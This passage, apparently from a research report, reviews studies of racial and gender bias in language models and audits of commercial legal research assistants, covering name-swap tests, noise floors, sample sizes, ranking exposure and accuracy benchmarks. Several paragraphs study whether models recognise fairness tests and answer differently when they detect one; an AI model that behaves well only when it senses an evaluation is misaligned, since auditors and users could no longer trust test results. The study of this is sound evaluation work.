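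The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. Across three models and three subjects, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues that gave clear racial gaps in opposite directions. A test with a single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is only a stand-in for the true direction, which is unknown. Names seldom differed from the majority, but the study used three lists of names that gave almost identical results, which may have shifted the majority toward their result.

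The results differ partly because models rarely infer race from some cues. Asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, between 5% and 36% from first names, depending on the model and the list, and under 2% from earlier conversations. Cues also convey more than race. OLMo never classed a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other models' answers, presumably because it was reacting to the grammar and vocabulary. A test that only swaps names would miss this effect. Whatever the cause, a client who writes in the dialect gets the different answer, and so might a lawyer who pastes the client's emails into a prompt.

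Two names chosen to represent the same group can give different results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate other groups' pain slightly higher than white men's. But the study used two names for white men, and nearly all of the gap came from one. Gemma rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. The researchers did not test this difference formally, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they might well have reported a bias against white men.

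### Question format and list position

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that contradictory findings about the same models can come from the question format. Lukk had 14 models judge invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. These effects are tiny, but an auditor who used only one format could report a bias for or against minorities, depending on the format.

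Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated one application, said yes or no to one, or ranked four. In the main tests, names were the only signal of race and sex. The 36 planned comparisons covered four contrasts between groups for each combination of the three fields and three formats. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

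A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. To check whether theirs could, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the triage rankings and ran their analysis again. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small.

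They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a gap of a size fixed in advance, using Lukk's published gaps as the limits. For hiring rankings, the data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions, which is within the limit of 0.067. This result took 3,000 extra ranking requests, which the researchers disclose they commissioned after seeing their first results. For lending and triage rankings, the test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk reported. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants still had an advantage of 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk found, but it was not statistically significant after correction.

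List order had at least as visible an effect on the rankings as race or sex. The application listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest gap between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect is larger. A lawyer who asks a model to rank four possible claims should still shuffle them and ask again.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false finding when they reworded the instructions and the ratings seemed to become sharply biased against Black applicants. Their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The gap disappeared once every application appeared equally often under each group's names.

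### Tests that models recognise

Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When the claimants' stories also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. The models may have given equal shares to identical appeals because they detected a test or had seen similar ones in training, but Lukk acknowledges that equal shares may also be the right answer. Random variation between stories may account for part of the $121, because it can raise an average that counts the size of each model's gap regardless of direction.

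Vohra and Ravikiran's results somewhat favour the simple explanation. Their models tied otherwise identical applications every time, even when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal treatment was not a special response to race. But when asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called 89% of these comparisons fairness or bias tests, with the same rate for hobbies and race. Because equal treatment and recognition of a test occurred together, the study cannot separate them.

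When models described in their own words the purpose of ranking applications that differed in quality, only 2% of the descriptions mentioned a fairness test. When the researchers gave them a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of these rankings, but also for 74% of rankings with no racial contrast. The list itself seems to have prompted that answer, so high recognition rates obtained this way are weak evidence that models recognize fairness tests.

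A provider could easily get a reassuring result by showing a model two identical client files side by side. Lawyers never have two identical clients, so equal answers in that test are almost no evidence of how the tool behaves in use.

### Answers that change on their own

A model may give a different answer when a researcher runs the same prompt twice. The rate at which this happens is called the noise floor, and a counterfactual test needs it as a baseline. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a version of Claude Haiku that made hospital decisions. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, which the prompt did not define. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to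 23.7%.

Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. It did not eliminate it in a model they accessed over the internet, which is how lawyers access commercial tools. Taking the majority of five answers reduced the Claude model's floor by 39%.

The share of answers that change when the name changes is called the flip rate. Let p be the chance of a "yes" with the original name and q the chance with the new one. Two runs with the original name disagree if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so that version's floor is 2p(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

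expected flip rate = average of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

Suppose a model recommends accepting a client's case in 50% of runs under one name and 60% under another. Two runs with the same name would disagree 50% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second, so the average floor is 49%. The difference between the names adds only its square, 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point. A ten-point disadvantage therefore raises the flip rate only from 49% to 50%.

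The result is worse if the auditor measures the floor with only one of the names. Suppose the model accepts Emily Becker's case half the time and Lakisha Washington's every time. Two runs with Becker's name will disagree 50% of the time, so her floor is 50%, and the flip rate between the two names is also 50%. An auditor comparing these figures would find no effect of the name, although changing it from Becker to Washington doubled the chance of acceptance.

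### How many prompts a test needs

Now suppose that a model changes 8% of its answers on a rerun and 10% when the name changes. To tell these rates apart, a researcher needs n prompts in each arm of the test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of prompts needed.

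In one arm, the model answers each of the 3,200 prompts twice without changes. In the other, it answers each of the 3,200 prompts once under each name. The two arms together produce 12,800 answers. This number assumes that the arms are independent, and using the same files in both would probably reduce it somewhat. Within each arm, however, every prompt has to come from a different file, because asking about 32 files 100 times each would mostly measure how the model treats those 32 clients. With only 200 files in each arm, the name would have to change about 17% of the answers for the test to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

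Even a flip rate clearly above the noise floor doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, because the changes may favour both groups equally. McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one group more often than the other. If the name changes the answer in 320 of 3,200 files, 178 times in favour of one group and 142 times in favour of the other, the test gives (178 − 142)² / 320, or about 4.05, just above the 3.84 needed for significance. The net advantage is only 1.1 percentage points. The test needs no separate noise floor, since random changes are equally likely to favour either group.

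A controlled test can still miss effects that cancel out. A model might favour mothers in custody disputes and male executives in contract disputes, and the total would look balanced between men and women. Separate counts for each area of law would reveal this, but the test would then need enough files in each area.

### What a null result can exclude

Young and Matthews's pain study, from November 2026, applied most of these precautions. Doctors have long undertreated minority patients' pain, so the researchers thought models might too. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and changing the patient's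 race or sex changed the answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

The result is very strong for pain ratings. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The result is much weaker for opioids. A first study with four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. On the 50 cases, the researchers could have called every difference in opioid offers negligible only by accepting gaps of up to 16 percentage points, and a gap that large would matter a great deal to patients.

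The cases also left little room for bias to appear. The clinician's answer was always to offer the opioid at the low dose, and nine of 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of white men. In an early pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. The researchers removed the rating because a copied number cannot reveal bias. Models in a legal test could likewise copy an expert's valuation of the claim if each file included one.

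Six differences were significant when each model was analyzed separately with a less strict correction. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated the patient's race.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. When the researchers ran Gemma 3 through an online service instead of on their own computer, high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points, although the numerical precision, software and prompt format also changed. These gaps affect every patient, so they are not social bias, but they mean that a test of one configuration is weak evidence about another. A legal research provider that replaces the model behind its assistant therefore needs to test again.

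### Actions instead of words

A model that describes everyone respectfully might still make biased decisions, so *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether models would advance a job applicant, approve a loan or escalate a patient's case. Four models made 7,909 decisions about invented people whose names suggested one of six combinations of race and sex. Some prompts asked the model to reason first, to simulate a debate between two reviewers, or to state whether it needed more information.

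However, each of the models' decisions was a single reply to one prompt, and no software carried it out. The benchmark is closer to the earlier yes-or-no tests than to a legal assistant that searches a database, reads what it finds and drafts a motion.

Its most useful contribution may be correcting a mistake in its own earlier draft. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two reruns. An audit of six groups needs six reruns for comparison, because six scores tend to spread out more than two even by chance. If an applicant's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs differ by about 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by about 10.1. Chance alone therefore produces a ratio of about 2.25, and the draft had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

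After this correction, the researchers separately tested whether some groups consistently scored above others. They found a consistent difference in four of 34 combinations of model, field and type of prompt, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each of the four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. In one, a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of the same applications with Black women's names. A small difference in scores can apparently become a large difference in decisions, perhaps because many applicants are close to the cut-off. The 50% and 65% figures come from only 24 applications, so the test needs repeating.

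The lending and triage tests detected no effect, but these results are less informative because each test used only 12 applications or patient files. With that sample, the chance of detecting a moderate effect (half the run-to-run standard deviation) was only about 48%. Asking the models to reason or debate did not consistently increase the differences between groups.

### Why older tests found more bias

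The simplest explanation is that models have improved. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of matched job applications. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. This fits the small differences in favour of Black people in the other 2026 studies. But GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the trend depends heavily on it. Models that favour Black applicants also still treat applicants differently by race, and a white applicant could fairly object to that.

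Another possibility is that the newer tests used cues too weak to affect the models' answers. Tonneau and colleagues' low recognition rates for first names support this explanation. But the four models that Morla and colleagues asked identified the intended race of every full name, and Young and Matthews found no disadvantage for minority patients even when the prompt stated their race outright.

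*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used much richer cues and did find a bias. It gave 2,484 résumés male and female versions that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive phrases. Five models estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. Estimates were higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up with four models and identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior recruiter. Much of the original gap came from phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. An employer might have a legitimate reason to pay a technical lead and a people manager differently, so the gap is clearer with richer cues but harder to call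 bias. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the result is also compatible with newer models being better.

If the models recognized the test, that would explain quite well why they treated identical applications equally, but it is a poor explanation for the other null results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, single applications and varied rankings also produced null results, yet the models never described a single application as a fairness test in their own words and seldom described the varied rankings that way. A model might detect a test without saying so, so this explanation remains possible.

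Improvement in the models seems the best supported of the three, at least for hiring and medical decisions that come with a complete file. But the tasks have also changed. Salinas and colleagues found their largest gaps when a model had to suggest a sum of money from very few facts. The 2026 null results come mostly from ratings and yes-or-no decisions, and none concerns the value of a legal claim, so they are weak evidence that a current model would give fair advice about a settlement.

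### What a sound test needs

Before testing settlement advice, a provider should decide how large a gap would matter, because this determines the size of the test. If suggested sums vary by $10,000 from run to run, as in the wet-floor example, detecting a $1,000 gap on a single file takes about 1,570 answers for each version of the client. To draw a conclusion about clients in general, the provider also needs many different files from the areas of law in which customers use the product.

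The provider should test every file under every group, using many names for each group, and present the versions one at a time instead of side by side. It should also use at least one other realistic cue, such as an email in the client's own words, and report the results for each cue separately. It should rerun each version unchanged, and test which group any gap favors as well as how often the answers change. To check the analysis, it can secretly lower one group's figures by $1,000 and see whether the analysts find the difference.

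The provider should run these tests on the product its customers use, including the search step and any hidden instructions, and repeat them whenever the underlying model changes. If it finds no significant gap, it should publish the largest gap consistent with the data, so that a lawyer can judge whether a difference of that size would matter to her client.

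## Observation of commercial legal search and research assistants

A commercial research service adds a document collection, a search engine and hidden instructions to its language model, so tests of the model alone are weak evidence about the product. Outsiders can still test the product by subscribing, running searches and checking the results. They have mostly measured which cases a service favours and how often its answers are correct. These measurements sometimes also show where a social bias could arise.

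### The same search in six databases

Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, ran the same 50 keyword searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Casetext and Ravel. She limited each search to reported federal decisions from one jurisdiction, so all six services searched almost the same documents and differences in the results came from the software. One search, in the federal trial court for Washington, D.C., was "job performance racial classification constitutional". Research assistants read the top ten results from each service for every search, 3,000 cases in all, and judged whether each case could help with a stated legal question.

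On average, 40% of the top-ten cases appeared in only one of the six services, and 25% appeared in two. About 7% appeared in all six according to Mart's introduction, but the ABA Journal's account of the study gives 7% for five or six services together. In a comparison of only Westlaw and Lexis Advance, 72% of the top-ten cases appeared in just one of the two. The services also differed in how many of their results were relevant.

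| Service | Relevant cases in top ten | Relevant cases in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67% | 78% |
| Lexis Advance | 57% | 64% |
| Fastcase | 45% | 49% |
| Google Scholar | 45% | 46% |
| Ravel | 41% | 44% |
| Casetext | 40% | 45% |

Two services can return mostly different results without either being wrong. If 100 cases are equally relevant and each service picks ten at random, they will share only one on average. But more than half of the results from four of the services were irrelevant, so poor matching probably explains part of the disagreement. The differences among those four are too small to rank them, especially as the research assistants who judged relevance agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

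Mart can only speculate, but she suspects that Westlaw did best partly because of its Key Numbers and its long record of what users searched for and opened. If she is right, the Key Number system helps lawyers find more of what they need, even though it can also hide a case that editors file under the wrong heading.

She calls the services' differing tendencies "biases", but explains in a footnote that she means a preference in a computer system and doesn't intend the word pejoratively. This report calls them system preferences. Some are very hard for a user to notice. In Westlaw, one of her searches returned 2,920 cases when she chose the court first and 4 when she searched first and filtered afterwards.

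The figures are now out of date. Mart ran one search in four of the services in 2013 and repeated it in 2016. The second time, Fastcase returned ten cases that it hadn't returned in 2013, and Lexis Advance returned seven. All seven had existed at the time of the first search, so the company must have changed how it ranked them. LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017, and the surviving services have since added language models. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on current products and published the results.

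The closest evidence is a 2022 study of antitrust law by Chang, McCabe and Lee, as described by the Harvard Library Innovation Lab. They compared results from Westlaw and Lexis with those of a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. The commercial services returned the classic cases in the field, while the topic model returned cases that were less famous but had influenced practitioners. The two sets hardly overlapped. The study covers only one field of law, but it suggests that the big services tend to return famous cases over less famous ones.

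### How much attention each case receives

Exposure puts a number on such preferences. Researchers can't usually watch users read, so they assume that attention falls with rank. A common assumption is:

exposure at rank r = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

Suppose a search returns four equally relevant opinions, two from appeals courts followed by two from trial courts. The first result gets a weight of 1 / log₂(2), which is 1. The second gets 0.63, the third 0.50 and the fourth 0.43.

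| Rank | Court | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appellate | 1.00 |
| 2 | Appellate | 0.63 |
| 3 | Trial | 0.50 |
| 4 | Trial | 0.43 |

The total is 2.56, and the appellate pair has 1.63 of it, or 64%. The trial opinions are just as relevant but get 36%.

No order of these four results splits exposure equally. The closest is to put one pair first and fourth and the other second and third, which gives 56% of the exposure to the pair with the top result. A service could average 50% by alternating which pair comes first from one search to the next. But the same search would then return different lists, and Verberne and colleagues point out that professionals expect the same results when they repeat a search.

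Equal exposure is not always the right goal either. Verberne and colleagues distinguish it from exposure in proportion to relevance. If the four opinions are equally relevant, the appellate pair should get 50% of the exposure under both standards. If an appellate opinion is twice as useful to the lawyer as a trial opinion, the pair should get four-sixths, or 67%, under the proportional standard, so a ranking that gives it 64% gives it slightly too little. Someone therefore has to decide how relevant each opinion is before anyone can use the calculation to identify unfairness.

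In law, that decision depends on the question. A published ruling by a federal appeals court binds the trial judges below it, while a trial judge's opinion binds no other judge, so a lawyer who asks what rule applies should see the appellate rulings first. But the Boston lawyer with the pepper-sprayed client wants to know whether courts have let similar claims go to a jury. Trial judges are the first to decide that, so their opinions may be her best evidence, and a fixed preference for appellate rulings would push them down. Mart describes a Fastcase feature that let users see the ranking factors and change their weights, which would allow a lawyer to rank the same cases differently for the two questions. Providers can also re-rank results themselves to even out exposure.

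The formula suits people who read less carefully as they go down a list. A lawyer who reads all ten results gives them roughly equal attention, whatever their order. Software that passes only the first ten results to a language model excludes the eleventh entirely. Ranking also cannot surface a decision that the service never collected, such as those in many of the prisoners' appeals in McAlister's study.

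### Why frequently cited cases rank higher

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab lists the ranking factors the companies have disclosed. Westlaw uses citations and looks for the documents courts cite most often on an issue. Lexis Advance ranks cases partly by how much of a landmark each one is. Fastcase uses sixteen factors, including citation counts and what past users did. None of the companies disclosed the weight of each factor.

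Citations are reasonable evidence that a case matters, but lawyers can cite only cases they have found. A high rank can therefore bring a case more readers and citations, which then keep its rank high. A ruling in favor of a prisoner who had no lawyer may never enter this loop. This account is plausible, but none of these studies tracked the rank and citations of the same cases over time.

Training can strengthen the preference for famous cases. Developers need many examples of queries with the right answers to teach software to rank cases, and paying lawyers to judge relevance is expensive. Researchers therefore often take a passage from a court opinion, delete the citation in it, and treat the cited case as the right answer. This method makes famous cases the right answer in many examples and never includes uncited cases as right answers. A model can then improve its score by favouring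 famous cases whatever the passage is about.

Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, measured how well popularity alone could retrieve cited decisions. They gave a search engine the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and counted how many of each judgment's cited decisions appeared in the first 1,000 results.

| Ranking method | Cited decisions found |
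|---|---|
| Number of earlier citations only, ignoring the facts | 39% |
| Keyword search | 62% |
| Keyword search plus number of citations | 71% |
| Keyword search plus what earlier judgments said when citing the case | 80% |

Picking 1,000 decisions at random from the collection of 15,729 would find about 6% of the right answers, so a method that ignored the facts still did much better than chance. In a collection of 1.84 million American federal opinions, citation counts alone found only about 9% of the right answers. That is also far above chance, but adding the counts to a keyword search did not improve the search in development tests. Popularity therefore seems to be a much more useful shortcut in some collections than in others.

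The last method in the table uses the words that past judgments used to describe a case. An opinion might be hard to find from its own text, for example, but a later judge may have summed it up as "allowing a claim by a restrained prisoner". The researchers checked whether those words helped or whether the method merely rewarded popular cases. When they attached the descriptions in the American collection to the wrong cases of a similar kind and date, the search performed worse than one with no descriptions, so the words themselves mattered there. A similar check on the European decisions shuffled only the strength of the matches, so it could not show which explanation was right. The method also can't improve the search for a case that nobody has cited.

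The tests also had to control for dates, because a lawyer who searched in 2017 could not have used citations that a 2016 case collected later. When Liu and colleagues removed the date limit in their European validation tests, about 15% of the method's apparent advantage over keyword search came from citations not known to predate the query. A provider that tests its search engine without such a limit will overestimate how well it finds recent decisions.

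Liu and colleagues did not train a ranking model, so their results show only that a popularity shortcut exists in the training examples. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, worked with New Jersey's public defenders to build a search engine for the office's past briefs. When they retrained search models on existing legal datasets, some of which take their correct answers from citations or quotations, the models got worse at answering the defenders' real queries.

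The researchers attribute this to artificial queries, not to popularity, and they searched briefs instead of opinions. Still, the result is a warning that software can score better on the standard legal tests while serving lawyers with poor clients less well. Before any retraining, even the best of eight models found only 37% of the relevant passages in its first five results.

### How often research assistants are right

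Errors become a bias problem when they affect some questions or people more than others. Early tests mainly measured the overall rate of made-up content in the output of tools from companies such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites one such study, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features from the same two companies, which say the features can compare the laws of all fifty states in minutes. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had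 helped build.

| System | Correct answers | Existing laws found | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The two commercial products had similar accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered "yes" too readily. For Alaska, it wrongly treated provisions on child support and on recovering food stamp debts as permission to deduct those debts from unemployment benefits. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws in the answer key.

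Neither tendency consistently favours one side. Many states let people keep benefits that the agency overpaid by mistake. If a tool wrongly reports that a state has no such rule, a worker's lawyer may not ask for relief, and the worker repays money she could have kept. If the same tool misses a rule that lets the state deduct food stamp debts from her benefits, her lawyer will be too optimistic. To find out whether the errors hurt workers or employers more, an auditor would have to sort the questions by which side a "yes" answer helps, which the study did not do.

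Lexis+ AI also gave different answers depending on how many states the researchers asked about at once. When they asked about three states at a time instead of all states, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI's answers did not change, but only because it answered "yes" to all 24 questions, and seven of those answers were wrong. Anyone who runs a counterfactual test on such a product should keep the search mode fixed, or the effect of a change in mode could be mistaken for an effect of the client's name.

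The scores are somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. The answer key was also incomplete. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 correctly identified laws that the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers did not recalculate the commercial scores. A check of three question types suggests that Westlaw AI would gain little, since only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives were correct. For Lexis+ AI, 3 of 8 were correct.

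The largest share of the missing laws concerned relief from repaying benefits. The researchers also found nine omissions for Michigan and none for Arizona or Kentucky, so a lawyer in Michigan who relied on the human experts would have been worse served than one in Arizona. Comparing a product with perfect research would hide any regional gaps in the human work it replaces.

A test by the benchmarking company Vals AI produced more favorable results. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three smaller legal products and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy on 210 research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 71%. Performance fell by 11 points on average when a question involved several states. The legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT did. Lawyers did better on about a third of the question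 types, particularly those that required distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting ones.

These figures are not comparable with those from the unemployment study, which used different products and questions. Participation was also voluntary. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from an earlier Vals test after Vals had evaluated it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). If providers withdraw when they expect a poor score, the published results will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

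The evaluations also become outdated quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that they appear slowly while the products change fast, and that each is a snapshot of particular tools and tasks. It also cites a test of citation checking in which newer models did not always make fewer errors than older ones, so an update may not fix a known fault.

A check for invented cases would miss some errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking Westlaw's and Lexis's assistants questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answers sound reasonable and cite real cases, but the cases often don't support them. This is one lawyer's experience, not a measured rate. Stammbach and colleagues had experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a general Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of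 the answers had problems. Some invented citations or misreported a source, and others missed a legal nuance or were incomplete. A busy defender has little time to catch such errors, so the same error rate may harm her clients more than a large firm's.

### Which version of the law applied

A model can also favour law from one period over another. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice. Until the end of 2024, the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. A model that learned the old rule will wrongly tell the tenant that her objection is invalid.

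Other questions had to be answered under the older law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an on-duty judge. Police gained the power to do this in August 2017, so the order was unlawful, although it would be lawful today.

The researchers compared models that answered from memory, models that could search the web, and models that received only the statute versions in force on the date of the events. The percentages show the share of answers with a fully correct outcome. The last column gives results for the version of the date-filtered system that used embeddings to find provisions. The rows on older law cover questions about a single provision.

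| Model | Law needed | From memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than its training data | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training data | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older than current law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older than current law | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older than current law | 37% | 40% | 50% |

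Filtering by date helped every model, and removing the filter in a smaller test substantially reduced accuracy. Scores from memory can overstate a model's knowledge because many questions had only two possible answers and a model could be right by luck. Without outside sources, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question about newer law. Refusals also counted as failures, although a refusal is much less dangerous to a client than a confident answer based on the wrong statute. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of its 113 questions.

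Web search favoured recent law. Models that used web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events before late 2014 than for later ones. The researchers found no significant difference for models that answered from memory or from the date-filtered statutes, which suggests that the web results were responsible. Prior and colleagues also cite a test on American case law that found models were much more accurate on modern decisions than on nineteenth-century ones.

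All the questions concern laws that changed, so the error rates are higher than an ordinary mix of questions would produce. The models are also not the latest. But whatever model a service uses, it can remedy these errors by storing each version of a statute with its dates. Otherwise, the errors would mainly affect people whose cases depend on old events, such as a prisoner challenging a long sentence or an adult suing over abuse in childhood.

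### How past outcomes influence an answer

A search that returns accurate, relevant cases may still push the language model towards a particular answer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with refund, warranty and similar claims in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model each request with the company's written policy and three very similar past cases, then changed only the recorded outcomes of those cases.

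One request came from a guest who wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. With no past cases shown, DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six. It approved none of six when shown three past cases, all minor complaints, labeled "deny", and all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across all requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points.

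The recorded outcomes had a smaller effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 (28 points) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (11 points), and the researchers detected no push towards them in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. For DeepSeek, the recorded outcomes mattered most when the past cases closely resembled the request. When a keyword search picked the cases from a store that included close copies of the request, changing the labels moved approvals by 71 points. Without those copies, the effect was still 25 points.

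A model should not follow past outcomes when a written policy should decide, but lawyers partly want it to, since courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. The danger in legal research comes from outcomes that were unjust or are missing from the collection. If judges once rejected one group's claims out of prejudice, a model that follows outcomes may recommend that the group's next client give up. The model may also overestimate the chances of winning an appeal if most of the appeals missing from its database are losing ones, as McAlister found.

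The facts of the past cases had a less obvious effect. With the outcomes removed, the researchers compared past cases that clearly deserved approval with ones that clearly deserved denial. All six Claude and GPT models approved the new request less often when it appeared beside the deserving cases, by 13 to 41 points. Ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with having no water at all. Similarly, if a legal assistant's search returned mainly notorious cases of prison brutality, the pepper-sprayed client's claim might seem weaker to it than it is, even though every case in the list had succeeded.

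No one has tested this on a legal product, and the researchers chose borderline decisions, where a small influence has the most effect. As a simple precaution, a lawyer can still ask the assistant to assess the client's claim before and after giving it any past cases, and question any large change in the assessment.

### What outsiders cannot see

None of these product tests compared results by race, sex or another protected attribute. Mart ran a search about race and job performance, but she measured only whether the cases were relevant to the question, not who the parties were. The accuracy tests counted errors by product, type of question or date of the law. These results can't show whether a service makes more mistakes for immigrants than for citizens, or ranks women's discrimination claims below equally relevant ones by men.

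A subscriber could test for both kinds of bias. She could give a research assistant the same file under different clients' names and compare the answers. She could also have lawyers judge the relevance of several hundred opinions, record the sex of each plaintiff, and compare the exposure of equally relevant opinions between the sexes. This would be slow and expensive, but it would not require the provider's help.

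Finding the cause of a difference in an assistant's answers requires more information than the answers themselves provide. If an assistant leaves *Jones v. Gelb* out of an answer about pepper spray, the collection may lack the decision, the search may have ranked it too low, or the language model may have received it and not used it. Each fault needs a different repair. A provider that keeps full logs can look up what the search found and what the model received, but the subscriber sees only the answer.

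Outsiders also don't know what lawyers usually ask. Stammbach and colleagues note that companies hold large numbers of real legal queries, almost none of which are public. The researchers had to collect their own from public defenders over three rounds of testing. Without such data, an evaluator can report that a product fails on 40% of her test questions but not how often it fails in daily use, because she doesn't know how often lawyers ask about the topics she tested, such as unemployment insurance in fifty states.

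Access to logs would not solve every problem for an auditor. Logs contain confidential details about clients, which limits what a provider can share. Legal queries are also specific. Verberne and colleagues cite a study of one legal search engine in which most of the queries a user entered in a month were unique to that user, so an auditor would find few repeated searches to compare. Clicks are also a poor measure of relevance, because people tend to open whatever is at the top. If a provider uses those clicks to train its ranking, a useful case that started near the bottom may stay there.

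## Trials of mitigation and what it costs

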